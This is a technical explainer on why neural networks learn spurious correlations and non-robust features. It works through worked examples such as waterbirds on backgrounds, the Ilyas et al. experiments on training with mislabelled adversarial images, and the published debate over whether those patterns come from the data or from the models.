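# Non-robust features and spurious correlations: why neural networks learn cues that fail in new situations

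## What are non-robust features and spurious correlations?

Neural networks rely on both spurious correlations and non-robust features. In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between some property of an input and the correct answer that holds in the training data but breaks elsewhere. For example, a network that recognises cows by the grass around them fails to recognise a cow on a beach. A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the correct answer on ordinary inputs, but that someone can reverse by changing the input very slightly, often too slightly for a person to see. If a network relies on faint pixel patterns, such a change can make it mislabel a photograph.

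These failures mostly follow from what the training procedure rewards. They can look like malfunctions because the same networks often score very well on standard tests.

### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, a developer collects examples that each pair an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as the kind of bird in it. The model is a function f with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. A loss function turns each of the model's answers into a penalty, which is small for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps so that the average penalty over the training examples falls. For n examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, the quantity to minimise is

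(1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM). "Risk" means expected loss, and "empirical" means that the loss is averaged over the collected examples rather than over every input the model might encounter. "Standard training" usually means ERM.

The formula has no term for why a label is correct. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that training a classifier this way does not favor tails or ears over other patterns that predict the label equally well.

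Developers usually test a trained model by measuring its accuracy on a random part of the data that they held back from training. Both parts come from the same source, so a pattern that is an accident of that source improves accuracy on both, and the test cannot reveal the problem. The model can fail under distribution shift, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it is used on, such as data from a different hospital, camera or season.

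### Core and spurious features

A feature is any function of the input that a model can use to predict. Examples include "has a hooked beak", "the lower half of the picture is blue", and an unnamed weighted sum of ten thousand pixel values. The word can mean either something the classifier computes to measure information in the input, or the information itself. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) uses the first sense, but adds that it also helps to speak of the information itself. For example, the beak in a photograph is distinct from the network's beak detector, which may detect beaks poorly.

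A core feature has the same relation to the label in all the situations of interest. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data, but its relation to the label changes or disappears elsewhere.

Statisticians use "spurious" differently, for any correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, show why the two meanings differ. The range of the tides correlates with the brightness of the night, but neither causes the other, because the phase of the moon drives both. A statistician would call the correlation spurious, yet a model that predicted tidal range from moonlight would do fairly well year after year. Very few of the machine-learning papers Bell and Wang surveyed relied on a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation on one of four other grounds: it was irrelevant to the task, it failed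 to generalise to new data, a person would not have used it, or it did social harm.

The definition above is the second of these, so whether a feature is spurious depends on where people mean to use the model. Grass is a good sign of a cow if the model only sees images from a camera fixed in one meadow.

### The bird on the wrong background

A small example shows how ordinary training can lead a network to learn a spurious feature without any error in the process. Suppose a developer wants to separate waterbirds from landbirds and has equally many photographs of each. The network can use two cues. The background (water or land) matches the bird's class in 95% of the training images. A shape cue, such as the outline of the bill and feet, matches it in 90%, because some birds are half hidden or facing away. Within each class, the two cues' errors are independent. A thousand training images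 divide as follows.

| Background | Shape cue | Images per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 855 |
| right | wrong | 95 |
| wrong | right | 45 |
| wrong | wrong | 5 |

The best way to combine independent cues is to add their log-odds. A cue's log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of how often it is right to how often it is wrong. This is ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94 for the background and ln(0.90/0.10) = ln 9 = 2.20 for the shape. When the cues conflict, the background's log-odds are larger by 0.75, which corresponds to odds of 19 to 9, or a 68% chance that the background is right. This matches the table, where the background is right in 95 of the 140 images in which the cues disagree.

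The most accurate classifier for these data therefore follows the background every time and scores 95%, and the shape cue never changes its answer. If the backgrounds became random, as they might if someone photographed the same birds in an aviary with painted walls, its accuracy would fall to 50%, the same as chance. A classifier that used shape alone would score 90% in both settings. If the backgrounds reversed, so that only 5% matched, the background classifier would score 5%.

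The optimisation worked as intended. Relying on the background gave five points more accuracy on the training data, and ERM uses only that data, so it doesn't measure the 40 points lost later. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) describes this kind of shift as a change in the proportions of groups. In training, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land each make up 47.5% of the images, and the two mismatched groups each make up 2.5%. With random backgrounds, the birds and backgrounds themselves are the same, but each group makes up a quarter of the images.

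The arithmetic depends on the shape cue being imperfect. If shape were right in every training image, its log-odds would be infinite and the best classifier would ignore the background. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) studies this case, in which the core features determine the label completely and the spurious ones only partly. The explanation in the table does not apply to networks that still rely on the background in this case.

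### Useful non-robust features

Random backgrounds change the environment, but a prediction can also be broken by editing the individual input. An adversarial perturbation is a tiny, usually invisible change, computed for a particular image, that makes a classifier give the wrong label. A useful non-robust feature predicts the label on natural data, but such a perturbation can reverse it, so that a pattern that used to indicate "cat" now indicates "dog". Ilyas and colleagues define it mathematically, as a condition on the correlation that remains between the feature and the label after the worst permitted change.

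An invisible edit can reverse a feature that sums faint differences over many thousands of pixels, because small changes to each pixel can add up to a large change in the feature.

A feature can therefore be spurious or non-robust without being both. The lake behind a duck is spurious, but small changes to each pixel won't turn it into a forest. A faint pattern in the texture of plumage might hold wherever people photograph ducks, which would make it a core feature by the definition above, and still be easy to reverse with a computed edit. The two senses of "feature" matter here too, because the lake in the picture is hard to remove, but the network's way of detecting lakes may be easy to fool.

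Many people nonetheless treat non-robust features and spurious correlations as the same problem. In their view, training picks up whatever superficial statistics predict the label, whether or not people can see them, and a model that depends on those statistics fails when they change. An adversarial perturbation is then the worst case of a distribution shift, chosen by an opponent. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) supports a weaker version of this view, in which reliance on unintended cues explains adversarial examples "at least partly".

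This is a persuasive account of where the problem comes from, since ERM rewards both kinds of feature for the same reason. But the evidence is against the prediction it suggests, that fixing one weakness in a model should help with the other. The standard defence against adversarial perturbations is adversarial training, which trains the model to classify perturbed images correctly. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested twenty adversarially trained image models on five benchmarks and found that they relied on backgrounds more than models with standard training did.

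Their explanation uses a linear model with separate core and spurious inputs, and an attacker who can change the inputs by only a limited amount. If the model uses only the core inputs, the attacker changes only those and leaves the spurious inputs unperturbed. This gives the spurious inputs an advantage even though they are worse predictors, so training against the attacker spreads weight onto them. The argument holds when the limit applies to the total change across all inputs (the ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ norms). When the limit applies only to the largest change to any one input (the ℓ∞ norm), the attacker can perturb every input by the full amount, and the effect appears only if the spurious inputs vary on a larger scale than the core ones.

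Defending a model against small perturbations can increase or decrease its reliance on backgrounds, so the trade-off does not always hold. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) analysed a similar case with one core feature and one spurious feature, and confirmed the theory on synthetic data. When the spurious feature was moderately correlated with the label, ℓ∞ perturbations made the trained classifier rely less on it. When the correlation was very strong, they helped only if the classes were easier to separate by the core feature than by the spurious one. These results are for a linear classifier on artificial data and do not overturn what Moayeri and colleagues measured on real image models. Moayeri and colleagues also allow that the spurious features in their experiments may not be the ones that earlier researchers blamed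 for adversarial vulnerability, so the two problems could still share an origin even though the same remedy does not fix both.

### Unfamiliar inputs and changed correlations

A model can do badly in a new setting without having learned a spurious feature. Suppose the shape cue is right in 90% of clear bird photographs but only 70% of foggy ones. A classifier that used only shape, as its developer intended, would lose 20 percentage points of accuracy in fog. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for detectors of fake speech in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*. A telephone connection that distorts every recording makes almost any detector less accurate, so the drop does not show that the detector learned the wrong features. But if the fakes in the training set happen to have unusual silences and the detector has come to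 depend on them, it has learned a spurious feature.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, make the distinction measurable. They set aside the features that determine the label and divide the rest into two kinds. Features that occur in only one of the two datasets produce diversity shift, while features that occur in both but go with different labels produce correlation shift. Diversity shift is half the total difference between the datasets in how often features of the first kind occur. To calculate correlation shift, they take each value of a feature of the second kind, add up how much the probability of each label differs between the datasets, and weight that sum by how common the value is in both. Correlation shift is half the total of these weighted sums. Each measure runs from 0 to 1.

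In the bird example with random backgrounds, water and land each appear in half of the training images and half of the new ones, so diversity shift is 0. The chance that a bird on water is a waterbird falls from 0.95 to 0.50, and the probabilities on land change by the same amount, so correlation shift is 0.45. It would be 0.90 if the backgrounds were reversed. If every new image instead showed a bird on snow, and no training image did, diversity shift would be 1 and correlation shift would be 0.

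Ye and colleagues estimated both kinds of shift in existing benchmarks and found that most benchmarks were dominated by one kind. Most training methods that beat ERM did so on only one kind. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) still uses these terms, applying them to tables of numbers. It removes connected regions from the training data and tests models on those regions. The paper's model, a sum of smooth curves, lost less accuracy there than a popular method based on decision trees. So unfamiliar inputs hurt most models, but some more than others, and the difference can be unrelated to spurious features.

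The two causes can combine, as in the snow example. The snowy background is unfamiliar, but it greatly reduces accuracy only if the classifier relies on the background, because snow gives it no useful information about the bird. A classifier that relies on the bird's shape would be unaffected. A drop in accuracy in a new setting could therefore come from either cause or both, and telling them apart requires a test designed to separate them.

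### Shortcut learning

In a 2020 perspective article for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Geirhos and colleagues gave the general pattern its usual name, shortcut learning. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Shortcut learning happens when training produces a model that relies on spurious features even though core features were available. Researchers had already described parts of this pattern as dataset bias, or as the Clever Hans effect, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture.

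In one simple demonstration, researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the objects to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned where the objects appeared instead of their shapes.

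A network could classify those training images correctly by at least three cues: shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three would also work on held-back images from the same source. Nothing in the training images favors shape over the other two, though people regard it as the obvious solution. The network's design also affects which cues it can learn. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned to use position, because it applies the same small filters at every position in the image.

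### Three tests for reliance on a feature

A conflict test uses inputs on which the spurious and core features point to different answers, and records which feature the model's answer matches. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate it with a picture of a cat with elephant skin texture, which standard image networks classified as an elephant. In the bird example, 140 of the thousand training images are conflicts, and the background classifier's answer matches the background in all of them. That answer is correct for 95 of the 140, so a tester who looked only at accuracy on these images would see 68% and might think the result tolerable.

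A conflict test measures only which cue has more influence on the model's answer. A model that had never learned shape would give the same answers as one that weighted shape at 2.20 and texture at 2.94, although the second model needs a much smaller correction. A cat with elephant skin is also an unfamiliar object, so its unfamiliarity may account for part of the model's response.

A randomisation test shuffles one feature across the inputs and leaves the rest unchanged, for instance by giving each bird the background from another, randomly chosen photograph. If accuracy falls, the model was using that feature. Shuffling backgrounds lowers the bird classifier's accuracy from 95% to 50%, while shuffling the shape cue leaves it at 95%. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) uses a related mathematical test. It combines the spurious part of one example with an independently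 drawn core part and measures how closely the model's output still follows the first example's label.

It is hard to shuffle one feature without changing anything else. Cutting a bird out of a photograph and pasting it elsewhere leaves edges that natural photographs don't have. Rubio and colleagues face the same problem with fake audio. They consider altering the silent parts of a recording a fairly clean intervention, because those parts contain little of the evidence of fakery. But filtering out a band of frequencies may also remove legitimate evidence, in which case a drop in performance is ambiguous. A test can also miss a cue that the model relies on. If three spurious cues always agree and the model follows the majority, shuffling any one of them doesn't change its answers.

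Worst-group accuracy can be measured without editing inputs. The tester sorts ordinary examples into groups by label and spurious feature, computes the accuracy in each group, and reports the lowest. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the corresponding loss, which replaces the average over groups in ERM with the maximum over groups. The background classifier is right on every waterbird on water and every landbird on land, but wrong on every other bird, so its average accuracy is 95% and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that, in general, when a model relies on spurious features, a high average can hide an unacceptable result for some subgroup.

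The measure also detects partial reliance on a spurious cue, which an average over balanced data can miss. We can add a second shape cue to the example, also right in 90% of images and independent of the others. The two shape cues have a combined weight of 4.39, against 2.94 for the background, so the best classifier follows the shape cues when they agree and the background when they don't. It scores 98.1% in training and 90% with random backgrounds. A classifier that used only the shape cues, and guessed at random when they differed, would also score 90% with random backgrounds. But on birds in front of the wrong background, the classifier that uses the background scores 81%, while the shape-only classifier still scores 90%.

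Researchers can sort examples into groups only if someone suspected the spurious feature and recorded it for each example. The groups of most interest also tend to be small. In a thousand test images with the training proportions, only 25 show a waterbird on land, and an accuracy of 50% measured on 25 images has a standard error of ten percentage points. Low accuracy on a group can also have other causes. For example, waterbirds photographed on land might be farther from the camera. Training a second model on images in which background and class are independent helps separate these explanations. If the second model also does badly on that group, the photographs are hard to classify. If it does well, the first model's reliance on the background is the more likely explanation.

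## Can a network classify images from patterns people cannot see?

Researchers can shuffle the backgrounds in a set of photographs because they can see them, but they can't do this with patterns too faint to notice. The evidence that networks use such patterns comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered by adversarial perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on adversarial examples whose labels all looked wrong to a person, and these networks still classified ordinary photographs far better than chance.

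### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network give that label. They measured the size of a change by its Euclidean length (the ℓ₂ norm), the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The search succeeded on every image they tried, and the changes were hard to see. On handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits barely readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while changes found by the search, about a sixteenth as strong, reduced accuracy to zero.

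Later attacks mostly use the gradient of the network's loss, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a small step in that direction, pulls the image back if it is now further from the original than the attacker allows, and repeats. To produce a particular wrong label, the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead.

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that a network fooled by an adversarial example is often responding to real regularities in the data that are easy to reverse. Other explanations assumed that the network was responding to something meaningless. Szegedy and colleagues thought of adversarial examples as rare "pockets" in the space of possible images, and other researchers blamed overfitting or the geometry of spaces with many dimensions.

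### Usefulness and robust usefulness

Their definitions apply to a problem with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature f turns an input x into a number, rescaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. E stands for the average over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

and γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

E[inf y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

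where "inf" means the lowest value that an attacker can reach with any allowed perturbation δ. A useful non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more. In the bird example, the usefulness of the background is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and that of the shape cue is 0.80.

Two features can be equally useful but differ greatly in robustness. Suppose the first is a single measurement that averages +2 in one class and −2 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 1. The second is the sum of 10,000 pixel values, which each average only +0.02 or −0.02, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. One pixel alone gives the right answer 50.8% of the time. The sum averages +200 or −200, and its standard deviation is only 100 because much of the noise cancels out. Both features therefore average two standard deviations from zero,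 classify 97.7% of examples correctly, and have a usefulness of 0.89 after rescaling.

If an attacker can change every number by up to 0.05, the strong measurement barely moves, and its robust usefulness is 0.87. The sum can move by 500, even though no pixel changes by more than a twentieth of its own noise. This lowers the sum's robust usefulness to −1.34, which means it now points to the wrong class.

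For features that are weighted sums of the inputs, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives robust usefulness as usefulness minus ε times the feature's sensitivity. Here ε is the size of the largest perturbation the attacker can make, and sensitivity is the most the feature can change per unit of perturbation. The sensitivity is 0.45 for the strong measurement and 44.7 for the sum.

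With more than two classes, a perturbation can make a feature indicate any of several wrong classes. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) therefore calls a feature non-robust if, after the perturbation, it correlates with another class instead of its own.

### Standard and adversarial training

Ilyas and colleagues show with a simplified loss why standard training does not distinguish between the two kinds of feature. If a classifier adds up its features, each multiplied by a weight w, the loss is (apart from a constant term)

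−Σ w · E[y · f(x)]

Raising the weight on a feature lowers the loss in proportion to the feature's usefulness, but the reduction does not depend on its robust usefulness. In the example above, ERM favors using both the fragile sum and the strong measurement because together they classify 99.8% of examples correctly.

Adversarial training changes the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as choosing the parameters θ that minimise

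E[max L(θ, x + δ, y)]

where L is the loss and the maximum is over all allowed perturbations δ. In practice, the developer runs PGD against the current network on each batch of images and then updates the parameters on the perturbed images. Under this loss, a classifier that relied on the sum of 10,000 pixels would do worse than one that ignored it.

The method works only if PGD finds something close to the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it reached nearly the same loss every time. They concluded from this that other gradient-based attacks would be unlikely to do much better, but they did not prove it.

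Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Compared with standard training, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unmodified test images from 95.3% to 90.8%, but raised accuracy under attack with perturbations of length 0.5 from zero to 70.9%. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so a perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly, changes each number by about 0.009, or roughly two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

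### Removing non-robust features from the data

If features in the data make networks vulnerable, standard training on data without those features should produce a more robust network. Nobody can list the features, so Ilyas and colleagues built a "robust" training set by using an adversarially trained network to filter them out.

1. Run a training image x, with label y, through the adversarially trained network and record its representation, meaning the activations in the layer just before the final decision.
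2. Pick another training image at random, whatever its class.
3. Adjust that second image's pixels by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, until its representation closely matches the one recorded for x.
4. Store the adjusted image with the label y.

The random starting image matters because the procedure controls only the features that the adversarially trained network uses. Other features stay roughly as they were in the starting image, whose class is unrelated to the label y, so they no longer predict y. This assumes that adjusting one set of features does not change the others, which the researchers could not check directly.

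They then repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter to produce a "non-robust" set. These images mostly looked like the random images they started from rather than the images whose labels they carried. The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images, without an attack and with perturbations of two lengths.

| Training data and method | No attack | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 |
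|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, standard training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust set, standard training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust set, standard training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, so the training method alone cannot explain the vulnerability. Networks can appear robust when the attack is too weak, so Ilyas and colleagues also ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps and tried a different attack. Accuracy levelled off at about 48%.

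That is still far below the adversarially trained network's 82.5%. Some of the gap is because the adjusted images differ from real photographs. Under the same attack, the network scored 77% on the adjusted images it had trained on and 62% on new images adjusted the same way.

The non-robust set is the more surprising of the two because a network trained on its pictures, most of which look mislabelled, classified ordinary photographs with 87.7% accuracy. But the procedure did not limit how much the pixels could change, so the pictures might still contain visible traces of the labelled class.

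### Training on images with the wrong labels

The next experiment did limit how much each image could change. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class t for each training image and used 100 steps of PGD to make an ordinary network classify the image as t. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation could have an L2 norm of at most 0.5. They stored each perturbed image with the label t, so a person might see a normal photograph of a cat labelled "deer". They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unmodified photographs with their true labels.

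They chose the target class t in two ways. In D_rand, t is random. In D_det, t is the next class in the list, so every cat is labeled "deer", every dog "frog", and every truck, the last class, "airplane". They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.

| Test photographs | Trained on original images and labels | Trained on D_rand | Trained on D_det |
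|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 96.6% | 87.9% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The baseline for Restricted ImageNet is less clear, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories in it are dogs. If the test images keep that proportion, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score 58%. Training on the false labels would not lead a network to do that, but the CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret.

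These results were unexpected enough that other researchers tried to reproduce them. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who were both sceptical at first, each independently rebuilt the experiments and found the same effect.

The new networks did much better than chance on real photographs, so the perturbations must contain patterns that predict the class of unmodified images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this result is hard to explain if adversarial perturbations only exploit meaningless sensitivities. Suppose a network has put a large weight on a feature that does not predict the label in new photographs. An attacker could fool the network by slightly changing that feature, and a second network trained on the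 perturbed images would learn to use it, but would then do no better than chance on real photographs.

### Why D_det is the stricter test

Another possible explanation for the D_rand results is robust feature leakage (Goh, 2019), in which the attack makes robust features correlate with the random labels. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by only 0.1. Because the labels are random, the feature is at first uncorrelated with them. The attack then moves it 0.1 towards "cat" in every image labelled "cat" and 0.1 towards "dog" in every image labelled "dog". This creates a correlation of 0.1, from which a network could learn the feature's correct meaning. The network would then classify real photographs using cat and dog features that people can see.

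In D_det the same leak is harmless. Every cat is labelled "dog", and the attack moves the feature only from +1 to 0.9, which still indicates a cat. The feature's correlation with the assigned label is −0.9. A network that used this feature would learn to associate cat values with "dog" and would misclassify real photographs, so any success on them must come from features that the perturbation reversed.

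Goh estimated that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy on D_rand, and found no evidence that they leaked into D_det. The 43.7% accuracy on D_det is therefore stronger evidence than the 63.3% on D_rand that a network can classify images from patterns people cannot see.

D_det also tests which kind of feature a network relies on when the two conflict. After training, the network associates the non-robust features of an ordinary cat photograph with "cat" and its robust features with "deer". Ilyas and colleagues found that the network gave the true label for 43.7% of test images, the shifted label for 16.2%, and some other label for the remaining 40% or so. Where one of the two kinds of feature determined the answer, it was usually the non-robust kind, even though the visible contents of the training images also predicted their labels.

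As a control, they built D_det again using an adversarially trained network to compute the perturbations. Small perturbations rarely change such a network's predictions, so these images should contain few reversed features. A new network trained on them matched the true labels on 5.8% of test images and the shifted labels on 65.5%. It had learned, for example, to call things that look like cats "deer", as a person would from the same pictures.

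The accuracies on D_rand and D_det measure how well a network can classify images when non-robust features are the only reliable guide, not how much an ordinary classifier depends on those features. Robust and non-robust features also overlap in what they predict. Standard training reached 85.4% on the robust set and 87.7% on the non-robust set. These figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't be separate shares of one total.

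### Transfer between networks

Adversarial examples computed for one network often fool another, even one with a different design or different training images. Researchers call this transfer. Szegedy and colleagues observed it in their first experiments. On handwritten digits, perturbations computed for one small network made a second misclassify 20.3% of images, and those computed for the second made the first misclassify 6.6%. Random noise stronger than either set caused no errors in either network. Perturbations also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data.

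Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool others, which would be hard to explain if the examples came from accidents in the first network's training. Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks trained on the same kind of photographs learn similar non-robust features, and are therefore vulnerable to the same changes.

This account predicts that if a network design is good at learning the non-robust features a particular network uses, it should do well when trained on a D_det set made with that network, and adversarial examples made for that network should often fool it too. To test this, they made D_det with a ResNet-50, a common image network, and trained five designs on it. The designs that then scored higher on ordinary test photographs were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when they were trained normally instead.

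The trend comes from only five designs, and one of them was ResNet-50 itself. Designs that resemble it might score high on both measures for other reasons. But Nakkiran tested the opposite case by constructing perturbations so that they would not transfer, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify real photographs. Engstrom and colleagues note that this result falls on the trend line from the five designs.

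### Two clouds of points

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a mathematical model in which they could calculate the vulnerability exactly. Each class is a cloud of points with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around its own centre, and both clouds have the same spread. The most accurate classifier measures distance in standard deviations, so a small difference between the classes strongly affects its decisions in directions where the points hardly vary. The attacker's changes are limited by their ordinary length, whatever their direction. The classifier is vulnerable because a change within that limit can span many standard deviations in the directions where the points hardly vary.

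In a two-dimensional example, two classes have centres at +2 and −2 along the first axis, with a standard deviation of 2, and at +0.2 and −0.2 along the second, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The centres are ten times farther apart along the first axis, but the second separates the classes twice as well because its centres are four standard deviations apart rather than two. The best classifier weights each coordinate by its centres' distance from zero divided by its variance, which gives 2/4 = 0.5 for the first and 0.2/0.01 = 20 for the second.

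This classifier is right 98.7% of the time. If an attacker moves each point by a distance of 0.3, less than a tenth of the distance between the two centres, accuracy falls to 33%. Almost all of the movement is along the second axis, where 0.3 is three standard deviations. A classifier that used only the first axis would be right 84% of the time without the attack and 80% with it.

In this model, adversarial training finds the correct centres but overestimates the variances. Where the true variance is s, the estimate is

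s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where λ gets smaller as the attacker's limit grows. (Ilyas and colleagues derive this for a slightly relaxed problem, in which the limit applies to the average squared length of the perturbations and not to each one.) For a limit of 0.3 in the example, λ is about 8.6. The estimated variance rises from 4 to 4.23 along the first axis, but from 0.01 to 0.156 along the second. The classifier therefore relies much less on the narrow direction, without dropping it.

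| Classifier | Second weight ÷ first | No attack | Moves of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40 | 98.7% | 33% |
| Adversarial training | 2.7 | 90% | 80% |
| First axis only | 0 | 84% | 80% |

Ilyas and colleagues also prove that, for a given total variance, the attacker gains least when the variance is the same in every direction. In that case, the two ways of measuring distance differ only by a constant factor.

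The model may also explain why adversarial perturbations usually look like noise. The most damaging perturbation against a standard classifier is in the direction of its weights. In the example, that direction is 83 degrees away from the line between the class centres, so someone watching the point move would not see it heading for the other class. Adversarial training reduces the angle to 64 degrees. In images, researchers have found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more like recognisable parts of objects.

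Photographs do not form bell-shaped clouds of data, so the model shows how this kind of vulnerability can arise but not how much of it arises this way in practice. Robustness reduces accuracy in this model, but it does not always have to. Ilyas and colleagues give another two-dimensional dataset on which standard training learns an accurate but fragile boundary, and adversarial training learns one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

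### How far the evidence extends

Goh showed that mixing a useful robust feature with a fragile one that predicts nothing can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust by the formal definition. Such mixtures cannot explain the D_det results, because the perturbation would reverse only the fragile part. The new network would then learn the robust part with the wrong label and fail on real photographs. The experiments therefore support a stronger claim than the definitions express, and Goh regards finding a definition that captures the difference as an open problem.

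People can recognise some of the patterns once the noise is reduced. A perturbation computed from one network contains a lot of noise peculiar to that network. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the perturbations from several networks for the same image, and recognisable shapes emerged, including the outline of a frog. At least some of the patterns are therefore faint, noisy versions of things that people use. People still cannot see them in the perturbed photograph, but D_det shows that networks can learn from them there.

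A feature's usefulness is an average over many images, so a useful feature can still give the wrong answer on particular photographs without any attack. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the standard networks on those images. Any two networks that make different mistakes will have some such images, so the argument depends on the paper's causal evidence rather than on the existence of the images.

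Engstrom and colleagues claim that non-robust features cause some adversarial examples, but they do not claim that these features cause all of them or that every network design would learn such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples "adversarial bugs" if they make no direct use of non-robust features and instead exploit blind spots in one network's weights. Fixing these bugs would not remove the vulnerability that comes from useful non-robust features.

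A trained network also computed every perturbation in D_rand and D_det. The perturbations contain information about real photographs, but the network determined which information they contain and in what form. Researchers still disagree about how much of these patterns comes from the photographs and how much from the networks that extracted them.

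## Do those patterns belong to the data or to the trained model?

If the patterns are in the photographs, training any network for accuracy encourages it to use them, and fixing flaws in the network will not protect it from attack. If they come from quirks of the networks used to compute the perturbations, better training methods might remove them. Ilyas and colleagues argued that the patterns are in the photographs. In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on their paper, along with the team's replies, and some of the commenters tested this claim with new experiments.

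### Visible features in the perturbations

Goh measured how much of the accuracy from training on D_rand could come from robust features that leaked into the perturbations. He started with a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, which scores each class with a weighted sum of the pixels, and used its ten scores as features. Because the scores are weighted sums, he could calculate exactly how far an attacker could move them and confirm that they were robust. He then trained a new linear classifier on D_rand using only these ten features. It classified 23.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The same procedure on D_det gave 6.81%, worse than guessing, as expected if the robust features there point to the wrong class.

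Goh compared the 23.5% with an accuracy of 88%, which is close to the figure Ilyas and colleagues reported for Restricted ImageNet. But his test used CIFAR-10, where they reported 63.3% for D_rand, so leakage could explain more of the CIFAR-10 result than his comparison suggests. He also calls the 23.5% a weak lower bound, since a deep network might find robust features that a linear one misses. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this concern was one of their reasons for building D_det, so other explanations have to account for the D_det result.

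### Adversarial examples without useful patterns

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that an attacker can also fool a network without using any pattern that helps classify real photographs. An ordinary attack meant to get a dog labeled as an airplane might make the picture slightly bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky. To avoid such patterns, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starting weights. Each step of his attack pushed the target network towards "airplane" and the other ten towards "dog". Changes that pushed all the networks towards "airplane" were of little use, so the attack ended up with changes that affected only the target network.

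He then repeated the D_det experiment with ordinary PGD and with his own attack. He limited either the change to each pixel value to 8/255 or the total length of the perturbation to 2.5, five times the limit Ilyas and colleagues used. The last two columns show how a network trained on the perturbed images classified ordinary test photographs.

| Attack | Fools a new network | Answers with the true label | Answers with the shifted label |
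|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit per pixel | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, limit per pixel | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, limit on length | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on length | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Both attacks fooled the target network more than 98% of the time. But a network trained on Nakkiran's images learned only what a person would learn from them, such as to call cats "deer".

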